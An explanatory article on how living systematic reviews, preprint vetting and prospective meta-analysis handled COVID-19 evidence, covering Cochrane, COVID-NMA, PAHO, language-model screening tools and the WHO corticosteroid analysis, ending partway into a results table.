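# Living systematic reviews and rapid review of preprints during COVID-19, and their use for AI safety findings

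## How COVID-19 findings were published, pooled and checked

A living systematic review summarises all the studies on one question, and its authors update it as new studies appear. Researchers proposed the idea in 2014 and tried it on a small scale before the pandemic. Dozens of teams adopted it from 2020, because COVID-19 findings were coming out faster than journals could check them or reviewers could combine them. Other scientists criticised individual papers within days or weeks of their release, either in new journals set up for the purpose or as volunteers. AI safety researchers also release much of their work before any journal has reviewed it, so the results of these efforts are relevant to them too.

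### How much there was to read

By the end of February 2022, five literature databases listed more than 314,000 articles and preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review) on COVID-19 and the virus that causes it. Roughly 14,500 came out every month in 2021. Totals vary with the database and the search terms. Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, searched titles for COVID-19 terms and counted 508,436 papers from 2020 to 2022, of which 68,150 (13%) were preprints.

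Preprints made up a larger share of the COVID-19 literature early in the pandemic, when doctors and governments knew least. In *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) found about 19,000 papers by the end of April 2020, some 35% of them preprints. By the end of October, the total had passed 125,000 and the preprint share had fallen to about 25%. Scientists posted 10,232 COVID-19 preprints in ten months on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine. They had posted 78 on bioRxiv during the entire Zika epidemic and 10 during the West African Ebola epidemic.

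Preprints' share of all COVID-19 papers understates how much of the new evidence they contained, because journals were printing many commentaries and letters. *COVID-19-Related manuscripts* (Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of the first three months in which 90% of preprints reported original research, compared with 21% of journal papers. Reliance on preprints was even heavier for treatments. *COVID-19 pre-peer review articles* (2021), an evidence check by the COVID-19 Critical Intelligence Unit for the health service of New South Wales, describes a sample in which 61% of 556 studies of COVID-19 interventions had appeared as preprints. Readership also grew, with monthly article downloads from medRxiv rising from 6,800 in July 2019 to almost 2.4 million in June 2020.

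Up to June 2020, medRxiv rejected 31% of the COVID-19 manuscripts it received at screening. But screening is a basic check that takes days, and many of the papers that passed it never went through anything stricter. Whitaker and colleagues found only 22% of COVID-19 preprints in a journal within a year of posting. Studies that covered only the biomedical servers and had longer follow-up give higher figures. *Evaluation of Publication of COVID-19–Related Articles Initially Presented as Preprints* traced 52% of medRxiv's 2020 COVID-19 preprints to a journal by October 2022, and *Pre2Pub*, which also covered bioRxiv, matched 58%. Even by the highest count, about two in five had no traceable journal version, though some of these may have journal versions that nobody managed to link.

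### From a study to a recommendation

Medical findings normally go through peer review before they reach patients. Researchers submit a manuscript to a journal, whose editor asks other scientists to scrutinise it. The researchers then revise it, sometimes after new experiments. Journals still reject almost half of submissions after this, and the researchers start again elsewhere. Fraser and colleagues put the time from submission to acceptance at about six months in the life sciences. The pandemic shortened the process less than early reports suggested. Drzymalla and colleagues estimated a median of 178 days from preprint to journal publication for COVID-19 papers posted in 2020 and 2021. An earlier figure of 46 days was lower because it counted only papers already published by mid-2020, which excluded those that took longer.

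A systematic review summarises all the studies on one question, using methods fixed in advance to find and judge them. Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews for health care, describes the procedure in its handbook (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). The team first publishes a protocol stating the question, which studies will qualify, and how the team will search for studies and analyse their results. At least two people then select the studies and extract the data independently of each other. Reviewers usually know some of the results before they begin, so without a protocol they could, perhaps without noticing, choose inclusion criteria that favour the answer they expect.

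Finally a guideline panel turns reviews into recommendations for doctors.

This process takes years. In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) traced 792 study reports to 73 reviews on the treatment of brain and spinal injury. The median time from a study's publication to its inclusion in a published review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. These figures cover only one field and exclude the months a study spends in peer review before a journal publishes it. Reviews were also commonly published more than a year after their last literature search. Within two years of publication, 23% of the reviews that had not been updated lacked new evidence that would have substantively changed their conclusions about benefits or harms. Guidelines are affected too, and Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues noted in *Living guidelines* that the evidence behind them is often not current.

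### How reviewers pool results

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, reviewers often use the risk ratio, which is the risk of the outcome in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. If the outcome is bad, a value below 1 favours the treatment. In an invented trial that Cochrane uses for training, 17 of 68 people given caffeine get a headache, against 9 of 64 given decaf. The risks are 25% and 14%, and the risk ratio is 1.78. The ratio alone does not show how much an effect matters. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, point out that a risk ratio of 0.75 could mean a fall in risk from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%.

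Every such estimate needs a confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. For the caffeine trial, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 3.70. It includes 1, so the trial cannot rule out that caffeine makes no difference. Strictly, the 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. *Fundamental Statistics*, a textbook appendix, explains that if researchers could repeat the study endlessly, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect.

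A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one estimate, and most methods for doing so are versions of a weighted average. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, give the commonest, the inverse-variance method:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × 1/SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/SEᵢ²)

Here Yᵢ is the effect in study i, and SEᵢ is its standard error, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be by chance. The formula multiplies each study's result by a weight, which is one over its squared standard error, then adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. Precise studies, which are mostly the big ones, therefore count for more. A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. For risk ratios, Yᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio, because a halving and a doubling should cancel out to give a ratio of 1, whereas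 the plain average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25.

Suppose a reviewer adds a second invented trial from Cochrane's training set, in which 2 of 31 people on caffeine have headaches, against 10 of 34 on decaf. Its risk ratio is 0.22, so caffeine seems to protect. The formula gives the larger trial 79% of the weight, and the pooled risk ratio is 1.16, with an interval from 0.60 to 2.22, which matches neither trial's result. The trials disagree by more than chance would readily explain, which statisticians call heterogeneity. It is usually measured by I², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences among studies rather than chance. Here I² is about 85%, which Deeks and colleagues would class as considerable, though they warn that I² is very uncertain when there are only a few studies.

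Reviewers facing heterogeneity can look for its cause, decline to pool the studies, or use a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. This method adds an estimate of that variation to each study's squared standard error before calculating the weights, which generally widens the confidence interval and shifts weight towards the smaller studies. Deeks and colleagues caution that this makes the bias in the pooled result worse if the small studies are the biased ones.

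The formula does not account for study quality. A trial with 600 invented patients would normally have a smaller standard error than a genuine trial with 100, and so would get more weight. Pooling reduces random error, but if several studies share the same bias, their average is biased too, and its narrow confidence interval can make it look reliable.

Reviewers therefore rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct could have distorted the result. The current Cochrane tool, which Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe, covers five areas:

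- how the researchers assigned patients to groups
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- how the researchers measured the outcome
- whether they chose which result to report after seeing several

Each area gets a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the trial's overall rating is at least as bad as that of its worst area. One team that used the tool on trials of community-based care spent about six hours of staff time per study.

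None of the five areas covers whether the trial took place or whether the data are real, and under the guidance, reviewers should not add others. Checking this requires a separate research integrity assessment, which may require individual patient data (the record of each participant), whereas a normal review uses the summary figures in the paper.

### Living reviews

Elliott and colleagues proposed the living review to address the delays they had measured. The review team searches the literature continuously and moves new results straight into screening, data extraction and the meta-analysis. An online document with version numbers replaces the fixed article. The amount of peer review depends on what has changed. If the search finds nothing, the team only updates the date of the last search. An editor can approve new studies that barely change the estimate, but if the conclusions change,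 the review goes back to outside reviewers for a quick assessment. Elliott and colleagues relied on automation to keep the workload manageable, citing work in which machine learning cut the manual screening of titles and abstracts by up to half for new reviews and by more than 90% for updates.

Each time reviewers rerun a significance test on a growing body of data, the overall risk of a false positive rises. Pooled estimates also fluctuate most when there are few studies, which is when readers most want them. Elliott and colleagues discuss two remedies. Sequential methods control the error rate across the whole series of tests, although they are controversial in meta-analysis. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which can be sceptical, so that a handful of early results moves the conclusion less.

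Three related terms are easy to confuse with "living systematic review". A rapid review is a systematic review that leaves out some steps to save time, and it need not be updated. A living guideline is a set of recommendations that a panel revises individually as soon as new evidence warrants it. A network meta-analysis compares many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly, and it may or may not be living.

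Researchers had little experience with living systematic reviews before the pandemic. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with people working on six pilots. According to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026), the first living review on COVID-19 appeared in April 2020. By November 2022 there were at least 97, nearly half of them on drugs and vaccines, though many had not yet been updated. The reviews overlapped a good deal. For example, four separate teams were reviewing the accuracy of rapid antigen tests.

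### Synthesis, vetting and the errors to catch

Living reviews speed up synthesis, the combining of many studies into one answer. Vetting means reading a single study closely and deciding how far to believe it. Review teams do some vetting when they rate risk of bias, but journals traditionally do most of it, and they had not yet vetted the preprints.

The pandemic led to faster ways of vetting papers. An overlay journal publishes reviews of papers hosted elsewhere, usually on preprint servers, so its editors can seek expert criticism without waiting for authors to submit their work. Rapid peer review is criticism of a single paper within days or weeks, and is different from the rapid review described above. In volunteer review, scientists comment on preprints without pay, through journal clubs, comment pages or platforms such as Outbreak Science Rapid PREreview, which Drzymalla and colleagues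 describe as offering structured reviews with numerical scores.

Formal withdrawals are a poor measure of how many errors COVID-19 papers contained, because a paper is withdrawn only after somebody has found the problem and somebody else has acted on it. Whitaker and colleagues cite a withdrawal rate of 0.26% for COVID-19 papers, about eleven times the rate for influenza. The errors fall into five types, which call for different kinds of checking.

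- Fabricated data: the study did not take place as reported, or someone invented or altered records. The paper may read perfectly well, and the proof often lies in the individual patient data.
- Flawed design: the data are real but cannot answer the question, for instance because the treated patients were healthier to begin with. A specialist can often see this from the methods section.
- Wrong analysis: the data could have answered the question, but the authors calculated badly, for example by counting eyes as if each were a separate patient. A checker may need the data or the code.
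- Overstated conclusion: the authors claim more than their results support. A common case is reading an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event and not its risk, as if it were a risk ratio. This exaggerates the effect, especially when events are common.
- Outdated summary: a review was right on the day of its last search, and later studies have changed the answer. What it lacks is currency, the inclusion of the studies available on the day someone reads it. Rereading the review will not expose the fault, because the missing evidence is in papers that came out afterwards, and somebody has to search for them.

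## COVID-NMA and Cochrane: living reviews that kept up and living reviews that stopped

In 2020 and 2021, dozens of teams promised to keep their COVID-19 reviews up to date. A few did so for more than three years, but most never published a second version. The teams that kept going used much the same methods as those that stopped, and seem to have differed mostly in staff, money and who controlled publication.

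### How COVID-NMA worked

COVID-NMA was an international project, led from Cochrane's French centre and supported by the World Health Organization (WHO). A systematic review usually covers one treatment, but COVID-NMA covered every treatment, preventive measure and vaccine for COVID-19 and posted the results on a public website. Davidson (2024) describes the project from the inside in *Integration of Various Types of Information in Living Systematic Reviews*. Researchers screened studies, extracted data and rated bias every day, and reran the meta-analyses every week.

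At first the team searched PubMed, medRxiv and other sources and screened the results by hand. Boutron's talk *The COVID-NMA initiative*, given early in the project, put the total at more than 45,000 records. To reduce this work, the team switched to two collections that others already maintained: L·OVE, a database of COVID-19 studies run by the Epistemonikos Foundation in Chile, and Cochrane's own register of COVID-19 studies. The team also checked trial registries every week for upcoming results. It used the Retraction Watch database to check for retracted papers.

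Pairs of reviewers screened the studies and extracted the data independently, as is usual in a systematic review. Each reviewer entered the data in an online form, and software flagged any field where the two entries differed. The pair settled disagreements by discussion, or a third reviewer decided. They used the trial's protocol, analysis plan and registry entry as well as the paper, so they could see whether the trial investigators had reported the outcomes they had planned. Pairs of reviewers rated risk of bias in the same way, with the Cochrane tool.

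If a paper left out a number that the meta-analysis needed, the team sent the trial's authors a form asking for it. Boutron listed requests for individual patient data only as a next step, though reviewers may need that data to detect invented patients.

Preprints needed extra work because they kept changing. When Boutron gave the talk, 64% of the evidence was in preprints. Of the studies posted as preprints, 30% had more than one preprint version and 25% also had a journal version. COVID-NMA and a group at the French national research centre, CNRS, built a tool that sent an alert whenever researchers revised a preprint or a journal published it. Two reviewers then extracted whatever was new.

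The tool recorded 135 trials that had appeared first as preprints and then in journals, and Davidson used this record to check how much they had changed. In the 109 pairs she could compare, the journal version came out a median of 121 days after the preprint. The effect estimates generally agreed, and the main interpretation did not change in any trial, although some outcomes were reported in only one version. Davidson excluded 13 trials because the preprint gave an interim analysis and the article a final one, and the results probably changed most in those trials.

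In a second study, Davidson compared preprint trials with journal trials inside 37 of COVID-NMA's meta-analyses. For each, she divided the odds ratio from the preprints by the odds ratio from the journal articles, so a result below 1 meant the preprints showed larger benefits. The pooled figure was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.09, which is compatible both with no difference and with preprints exaggerating benefits substantially. At least half of the meta-analyses contained only two trials. Still, waiting for the journals would have taken about four months per trial, and these data give no evidence that it would have made the results much more accurate.

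After external quality control, the team reran the analyses, graded the certainty of the evidence, and posted the results online with the bias ratings for each trial. Guideline developers such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) could also get the underlying database. *The COVID-NMA project* (Chaimani, 2022) reports that by 2022 software partly or fully automated mapping registered trials, screening, uploading new studies and running the statistics. Extracting data and rating the bias of observational studies were still slow.

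The "NMA" in COVID-NMA stands for network meta-analysis, which proved the hardest part of the plan to carry out. Comparing two drugs through their separate trials against standard care works only if the trials are similar in everything else that affects the result, such as how ill the patients were, which statisticians call the transitivity assumption. In COVID-19 trials "standard care" varied, and in some hospitals it included antivirals, steroids or antimalarials. An early version of the network had 61 comparisons, and 55 of them came from a single trial each, so nobody could check the assumption. The team gave up on one large network and planned smaller ones with more similar trials. Chaimani also warned against relying too heavily on statistical synthesis with so few data.

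At one count late in the project, COVID-NMA had collected 4,591 studies of treatments and fully extracted data from 874 studies with results. These were 576 randomised trials of treatments, 17 of prevention and 186 of vaccines, plus 95 observational studies of vaccines. Much of the difference between the totals is probably registered trials that had not reported any results.

Even this team could not keep up the original pace. On 1 March 2022 it restricted the treatment reviews to antivirals and drugs that act on the immune system, and began updating every two weeks instead of every week. It closed the project in August 2023.

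### The Pan American review

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, ran a second review of all drug treatments. *Delivering rapid, up-to-date, high-quality evidence is feasible during health emergencies* (Izcovich, Peiris and colleagues, 2025) describes how it grew. The first version, dated 22 April 2020, covered 18 interventions and 44 studies, only 13 of them randomised trials. The last, dated 30 November 2023, covered 305 interventions and 924 randomised trials. The team published 48 updates between the two, about one every four weeks.

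A fairly small group managed this by relying on other people's work. L·OVE had already gathered more than 5.3 million records and identified about 378,000 primary studies, and it notified the PAHO team of each new article that looked eligible. Two reviewers still screened the titles and abstracts independently, but the team sometimes checked its risk-of-bias ratings against those of COVID-NMA and a similar review in the *BMJ* instead of having a second reviewer rate each trial. Izcovich and colleagues call their methods shortcuts. PAHO published the updates itself, so the team did not have to wait for a journal.

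The review reported each result as an absolute effect. It set the threshold for a difference that would matter to patients at one percentage point for deaths and two for mechanical ventilation. The team rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, a widely used scale from very low to high. In severe disease, there was high-certainty evidence of benefit for steroids, tocilizumab and baricitinib. For most of the 305 interventions, certainty was very low because the trials were small or had serious weaknesses. The review's 48 updates could not make up for weak trials, but they did let a health ministry see that the evidence for a much-discussed drug was still poor.

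Izcovich and colleagues say that their own review often reached its findings weeks or months before other reviews and guidelines, including WHO's living guideline. They also report that officials in Argentina drew on the review for treatment protocols and officials in El Salvador drew on it for drug guidelines.

### Cochrane's 25 living reviews

Cochrane had helped to develop living reviews before the pandemic, so its record is a fair test of the idea. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, searched the Cochrane database on 1 June 2023 and found 25 living reviews of COVID-19. Sixteen covered treatments, and the rest covered prevention, diagnosis or a possible cause of complications. One review, of ivermectin, covered both treatment and prevention. Turner was one of the researchers who first proposed living reviews, and both Turner and McDonald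 hold editorial roles at Cochrane, so they are unlikely to have wanted a bad result.

Of the 25 reviews, 13 had no updates, eight had one, and four had more than one. Six teams had planned to update their reviews every four to six months, but only one kept to that schedule.

To measure how much evidence the reviews lacked, De Silva and colleagues needed a list of all the trials the reviews could have included. They used the list of treatment and prevention trials kept by the team behind Australia's living COVID-19 guidelines, and compared it with the 16 reviews on those subjects that still called themselves living. They left out retracted trials, trials that compared two active drugs, and results known only from press releases. Of the 241 trials that fitted the reviews' criteria, the reviews had included or explicitly excluded 118 and listed four more as awaiting assessment. The other 119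 were missing, and every review but one lacked at least one trial.

Researchers published 69 of the missing trials, with over 22,000 participants, after the latest version of the review had come out. Another 49, with over 14,000 participants, appeared between the day the authors submitted the review and the day Cochrane published it. Only one, a preprint on 64 people, was already public when the authors ran their search. So the authors had searched well, but their reviews took a median of 152 days to go from search to publication. After that, most authors did not search again, or did not publish what they found.

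A missing trial does not necessarily make a review wrong, and De Silva and colleagues did not recalculate any results. Most of the authors they interviewed accepted that their searches were out of date but believed their conclusions still held, and they may have been right. Of the 12 reviews with updates, six reported in the latest version that the conclusions had changed, two reported no change, and four did not say. Some teams updated only when they expected a change, which raises the proportion that changed, but readers still have good reason to want evidence beyond the authors' belief.

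Surveys of living reviews outside Cochrane found similar problems. Of the 97 living reviews on COVID-19 published by November 2022, only 34 (35%) had ever been updated. In a survey of 213 living reviews on all subjects, cited by De Silva and colleagues, the share was 38%. Tiguman, Silva and Galvão, in *Comparison of Updates to Living Systematic Reviews Related to COVID-19*, found a higher share, 60% of 52 reviews, but their sample stopped at the end of 2020, and early reviews were updated more often. Among the 97, seven of the nine from the first half of 2020 had been updated, compared with seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021, although the later group had also had more than a year to publish an update. Tiguman and colleagues also found that COVID-19 teams took an average of nine months to produce a first update, compared with 30 months for teams working on other subjects.

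### Why the updates stopped

De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors who together had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews. The group is small, and authors who agree to discuss a stalled review may differ from those who don't reply, but the interviewees' explanations fit the dates and what other teams have reported.

One problem was the volume of screening. For diagnostic tests especially, poor studies multiplied faster than good ones. One author's team retired its review because it was reading more and more papers without being able to tell readers anything new. A living review of infections without symptoms had to recruit 20 volunteers because its weekly search brought in 100 to 200 new records, too many for its core team of seven. The amount of work is hard to predict at the outset. Natarajan and colleagues report that in the pilots Millard and colleagues studied before the pandemic,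 teams screened from 3 to 300 records a month, and individual authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours.

Many authors were clinicians who had made time for reviews in 2020 because the need was obvious, but by 2022 the reviews were competing with their ordinary work. Funding also ran out around then. *Informing pandemic management in Germany with trustworthy living evidence syntheses* (Kunzler, Iannizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes CEOsys, a network of 18 German university hospitals whose members published 22 Cochrane reviews, including a much-cited one on ivermectin. The German government funded the network for 16 months, from September 2020 to December 2021, and setup took about four of them. A successor project started a year after the funding ended, and by then many of the trained researchers and assistants had left.

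Even when authors finished an update, the publisher could delay it. Of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, Cochrane published 18 within three months. Of the 13 submitted later, it published none that quickly, and ten took more than six months. De Silva and colleagues link the slowdown to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial process. One author said that each version was current when submitted but out of date when published, by which time the team was already working on the next one. This delay alone accounts for the 49 trials that came out while reviews were waiting.

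The last problem was that authors had no way to tell readers a review's status, such as when they had decided that no update was needed. One author complained that "nobody knows what we are thinking". In June 2023, 20 of the 25 reviews were still presented as living. De Silva and colleagues call the inactive ones "zombie" reviews. In 2016, Cochrane had proposed labelling reviews "up to date", "update pending" or "no update planned", but it never introduced the labels.

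The problem also occurs outside Cochrane. The Infectious Diseases Data Observatory (IDDO), a research group that shares data on neglected and emerging infections, keeps a living review of registered COVID-19 trials. In a notice on *COVID-19 Living Systematic Review Trials*, IDDO promised that the resource would return in July 2024. In 2026, IDDO's *Living Systematic Review* page had both a "last updated" date in May and a notice that the resource was under maintenance, so a visitor could not tell from the page whether anyone was still adding trials.

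Two simple methods let readers distinguish a review left unchanged because checks found nothing important from one that has been abandoned. Cochrane's review of nirmatrelvir with ritonavir (Paxlovid) had a public spreadsheet of the studies found between versions. No other team among the 20 gave readers any way to see evidence that had emerged since publication. The journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* published short alerts when new studies left a review's conclusions unchanged, and full updates when the conclusions changed.

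### Reviews of the same question

While many reviews went without updates, several teams duplicated each other's work. COVID-NMA, PAHO, the *BMJ* review and a fourth project all covered every drug treatment for COVID-19. The fourth project's protocol, *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, specified weekly searches and two independent reviewers for every trial. The 97 living reviews also included four on vaccine effectiveness and three on long-term symptoms. Kunzler and colleagues say that CEOsys, which started five months after WHO declared a pandemic, found other groups already working on its topics, and that informal contact with them did not prevent overlap.

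Some of the overlapping teams shared members. Izcovich and Gabriel Rada, who both worked on the PAHO review, also co-wrote *Drug treatments for mild or moderate covid-19* (Ibrahim, Siemieniuk and colleagues, 2025), a later network meta-analysis in the *BMJ*.

Some duplication is useful. PAHO could take shortcuts on bias ratings because two other teams had rated the same trials. Another team may also carry on when one stops. The *BMJ* review's last version came out in March 2022, before it covered Paxlovid, and PAHO's in November 2023, according to *Evidence about clinical management*, McMaster Health Forum's inventory of COVID-19 reviews. Different searches also find different studies. *Living evidence syntheses for long COVID therapeutics* (Atkins, Glasziou and colleagues, 2026) describes how three teams with living reviews on long COVID joined forces. According to Natarajan and colleagues'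 summary, the combined collection held 218 randomised trials, which fell to 102 once the teams agreed on what counted, and only about a quarter of the trials had been found by all three searches. Some of that disagreement must come from the different definitions, but probably not all of it.

Four teams can keep these benefits without each copying the same figures out of the same papers. They can share a database of studies and extracted data, as PAHO did with L·OVE, and still judge the evidence separately.

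### When to start and when to stop

Teams thought much more about starting living reviews than about ending them. *A living critical interpretive synthesis to yield a framework* (Mansilla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 208 articles on how to run living reviews, and only 22 of them discussed when to stop.

Their framework divides the reasons for starting a living review into demand and supply. On the demand side, the question should be a priority for decision-makers. On the supply side, new studies should be likely to change the current evidence. According to Natarajan and colleagues, a German team that had reviewed COVID-19 vaccines added that a team also needs enough staff and enough capacity to publish the updates. By that standard, many of the living reviews begun in 2021 should have been ordinary reviews.

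A living review can stop when the reasons for starting it no longer hold. Decision-makers may no longer need an answer, or may need an answer to a different question. New studies may have stopped appearing, or may have become so unlikely to change the result that reading them is a waste of effort. A team can also set an end date in advance. The *BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which the editors and authors decide whether to continue it. Mansilla and colleagues planned their own article this way, committing to a new search every 12 months and at least three updates.

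Few living reviews announced that they had stopped. Natarajan and colleagues cite a survey of 76 living reviews, none of which carried a retirement notice. Of those with a fixed schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update.

### Testing the same question repeatedly

Reviews that keep going have an extra risk of false positives because they test repeatedly, a risk that abandoned reviews mostly avoid. Suppose a drug does nothing, and reviewers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With one test, the risk of a false positive is 5%.

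If every test used entirely new data, the risk after five tests would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A living review reuses the old data and adds to them, so successive results resemble each other and the risk is lower. When each update adds the same amount of information, the test statistic after k updates is

Zₖ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) ÷ √k

Here X₁ is the result from the first batch of data, X₂ the result from the second, and so on. Each is scaled so that, for a useless drug, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers declare an effect if Zₖ goes above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a useless drug, the chance that this happens at least once is 5% for one look, 8% for two, about 14% for five and about 32% for fifty. A team that kept testing forever would be certain to declare an effect eventually.

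COVID-NMA reran its analyses weekly and PAHO published 49 versions, but the risk from repeated analysis was lower for any single drug than those totals suggest. A rerun only counts as a new look if new trials have come in, and most drugs had very few trials. The drugs with the most trials were most at risk. Natarajan and colleagues note that poor estimates of heterogeneity also make the problem worse.

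Statisticians have put forward four main corrections:

- The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running total of random results can be expected to stray. The method based on it shrinks the test statistic by a factor that grows slowly as data accumulate.
- Shuster's method borrows from the monitoring of single trials and applies one stricter threshold at every look.
- Trial sequential analysis first calculates how many participants a conclusive answer would need. The threshold is very strict while the review has only a small fraction of them, and relaxes as the total approaches the target.
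- Sequential meta-analysis also sets boundaries in advance, and the reviewers stop when the accumulated evidence crosses one.

The last two also guard against missing a real effect and allow for heterogeneity. Trial sequential analysis is by far the most widely used method, but no method has proved best in general. Very little of this work covers network meta-analysis.

Natarajan and colleagues report that Nikolakopoulou, Schwarzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that many living reviews need no correction at all. The corrections come from clinical trials, where a significant interim result can end the trial, so a chance early result can become the final one. A living review that only reports the best current estimate continues after a significant result, and if that result was a fluke, later trials will move the estimate back toward the true value. On this view, a correction matters only if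 the result triggers a decision, such as making a new recommendation in a living guideline or agreeing to pay for a drug.

This is right for a review that continues. Many did not, and some were stopped because the answer looked settled. One recommended reason for ending a review is that its findings are unlikely to change. If a team judges that by statistical significance, it has adopted a stopping rule without correcting for it. A false positive in the last version then remains, because no later trials are added that could overturn it. A team that wants to avoid corrections should therefore choose a stopping date in advance that does not depend on the results.

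### Whether language models can do the work

One could argue that the reviews failed for lack of labour, and that language models can now supply it. COVID-NMA's experience gives this some support, since extraction was still slow after the team had automated much of the rest of the work. Natarajan and colleagues summarise several tests from 2025 and 2026.

Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to screen titles and abstracts for a living review. With refined instructions, the model kept every study that the human reviewers eventually included. It kept between 58% and 100% of the records the reviewers had passed at the title and abstract stage, depending on the update. The dropped records hardly matter if the reviewers would have excluded them at the next stage anyway. In simulations, the model reduced the screening work by 65% to 85%.

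Fuller-Tyszkiewicz, Jones and colleagues (2026) tried a purpose-built screening platform on seven reviews. On average, people read 36% of the records before the software indicated that it was safe to stop. The researchers checked a sample of the rejected records and found no mistakes. They estimated that the platform would save about seven weeks on a review with 10,000 records.

Extraction is harder. Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2025) had two models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, extract the same data separately, much as COVID-NMA's pairs of researchers did. The models agreed on 87% of items, and 94% of those shared answers were correct. Where they disagreed, each model was right only 40% to 50% of the time, and having them criticise each other's answers raised accuracy to 76%. A human could check the disagreements, but nothing would flag the 6% of shared answers that were wrong, which come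 to about one in twenty of all items. One wrong death count in a large trial can noticeably shift a pooled estimate.

Those three models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the figures are better read as a minimum. Averages across many tools are less informative. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) gathered 24 studies of 34 tools and found that, on average, the tools caught 96% of what they should have. But their precision, the share of what they flagged that was correct, ranged from 0.2% to 100%.

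It is hard to say what the correct risk-of-bias rating for a trial is, so when a model and a human disagree, the human may be the one who is wrong. When a team running a living review of psoriasis drugs switched to the newer Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, 45% of the trials moved to a different category for one outcome and 60% for another. Agreement between human raters was only fair or moderate.

On this evidence, screening and much of the data extraction no longer need to stop a living review. That would have helped the authors who stopped because of the workload, and it would have made the missing updates less work to produce. It would have done much less to shorten the wait between submission and publication at Cochrane, where the reviews submitted after October 2021 were already written and every one took more than three months to come out. Only one of the 34 tools that Song and colleagues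 found dealt with publishing updates.

The Paxlovid team's spreadsheet suggests a way to use the models without depending on the editors. A model could search every week and add each eligible trial to a public list beside the review, with the trial's size, its main result, and a note that nobody had assessed it yet. People would still check the data before updating the pooled estimate, but readers would see at once whether the review was missing one small trial or a dozen large ones.

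## The steroid meta-analysis and the WHO living guideline

In the summer of 2020 a WHO working group avoided most of the delays that held up Cochrane's living reviews. It collected results from seven trials of corticosteroids, most of them still unpublished, pooled them, and gave the result to a guideline panel that WHO had already convened. The meta-analysis and the recommendation both came out on 2 September 2020.

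Corticosteroids are cheap drugs that suppress inflammation. They might help if the immune response was causing the damage in severe COVID-19, or do harm if they weakened patients' ability to fight the virus. In March 2020 WHO advised against using them routinely. *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients During the Early COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that nobody had data showing that they worked, and indirect evidence suggested side effects such as secondary infections and slower clearance of the virus.

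Pooling published studies did not settle whether steroids reduced deaths. *Efficacy and Safety of Corticosteroid Treatment in Patients With COVID-19*, an ordinary meta-analysis, combined six studies of 2,349 people and found a risk ratio for death of 1.59, with an interval from 0.69 to 3.66. Steroids could therefore have cut deaths by nearly a third or more than tripled them. The studies' results were also highly inconsistent, with an I² of 93.5%. The review included cohort studies, in which doctors choose who gets the drug. If they choose the sickest patients, the drug will look harmful.

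### What makes a meta-analysis prospective

Reviewers usually start a meta-analysis after the studies have reported. In a prospective meta-analysis, researchers choose the trials and fix the analysis before they know the trials' results. The WHO group REACT (Rapid Evidence Appraisal for COVID-19 Therapies) published a summary of its protocol as *Corticosteroid therapy for critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Sterne, Diaz and colleagues, 2020). The group searched registries, which list trials whether or not they have results, and asked WHO's networks about other trials. According to a journal summary, *Systemic Corticosteroids in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* (2020), the trials' senior investigators joined weekly calls to work out the protocol, and REACT then invited the trials to take part.

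The protocol set one main outcome, death from any cause within 28 days, and specified the statistical methods, the subgroups and the dose that would count as high. Each trial team then reported how many patients had died and how many had survived in each arm, overall and by subgroup. The teams also filled in a form on how they had run their trial, and REACT used these forms to rate risk of bias.

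This limits selective reporting at several points. Trials with disappointing results are in the registry too, so they stay in the pool even if no journal publishes them. Under the protocol, every trial team reports deaths, so none can substitute a more flattering outcome. The analysts who pool the results can't try several methods and keep the one that gives the most favorable answer.

These protections were weaker for RECOVERY, the largest trial, which had released a preliminary report in June. WHO set up the meta-analysis partly to build on RECOVERY's data, so the planners already knew the trial's preliminary results. The analysis could be fully prospective only for the other six trials.

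### What the seven trials found

*Association Between Administration of Systemic Corticosteroids and Mortality Among Critically Ill Patients* (Sterne, Murthy and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,703 patients in 12 countries. Of the 678 patients assigned to steroids, 222 died (33%), compared with 425 of the 1,025 assigned to usual care or placebo (41%).

| Analysis | Trials | Patients | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
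|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, fixed-effect (main analysis) | 7 | 1,703 | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.82 |
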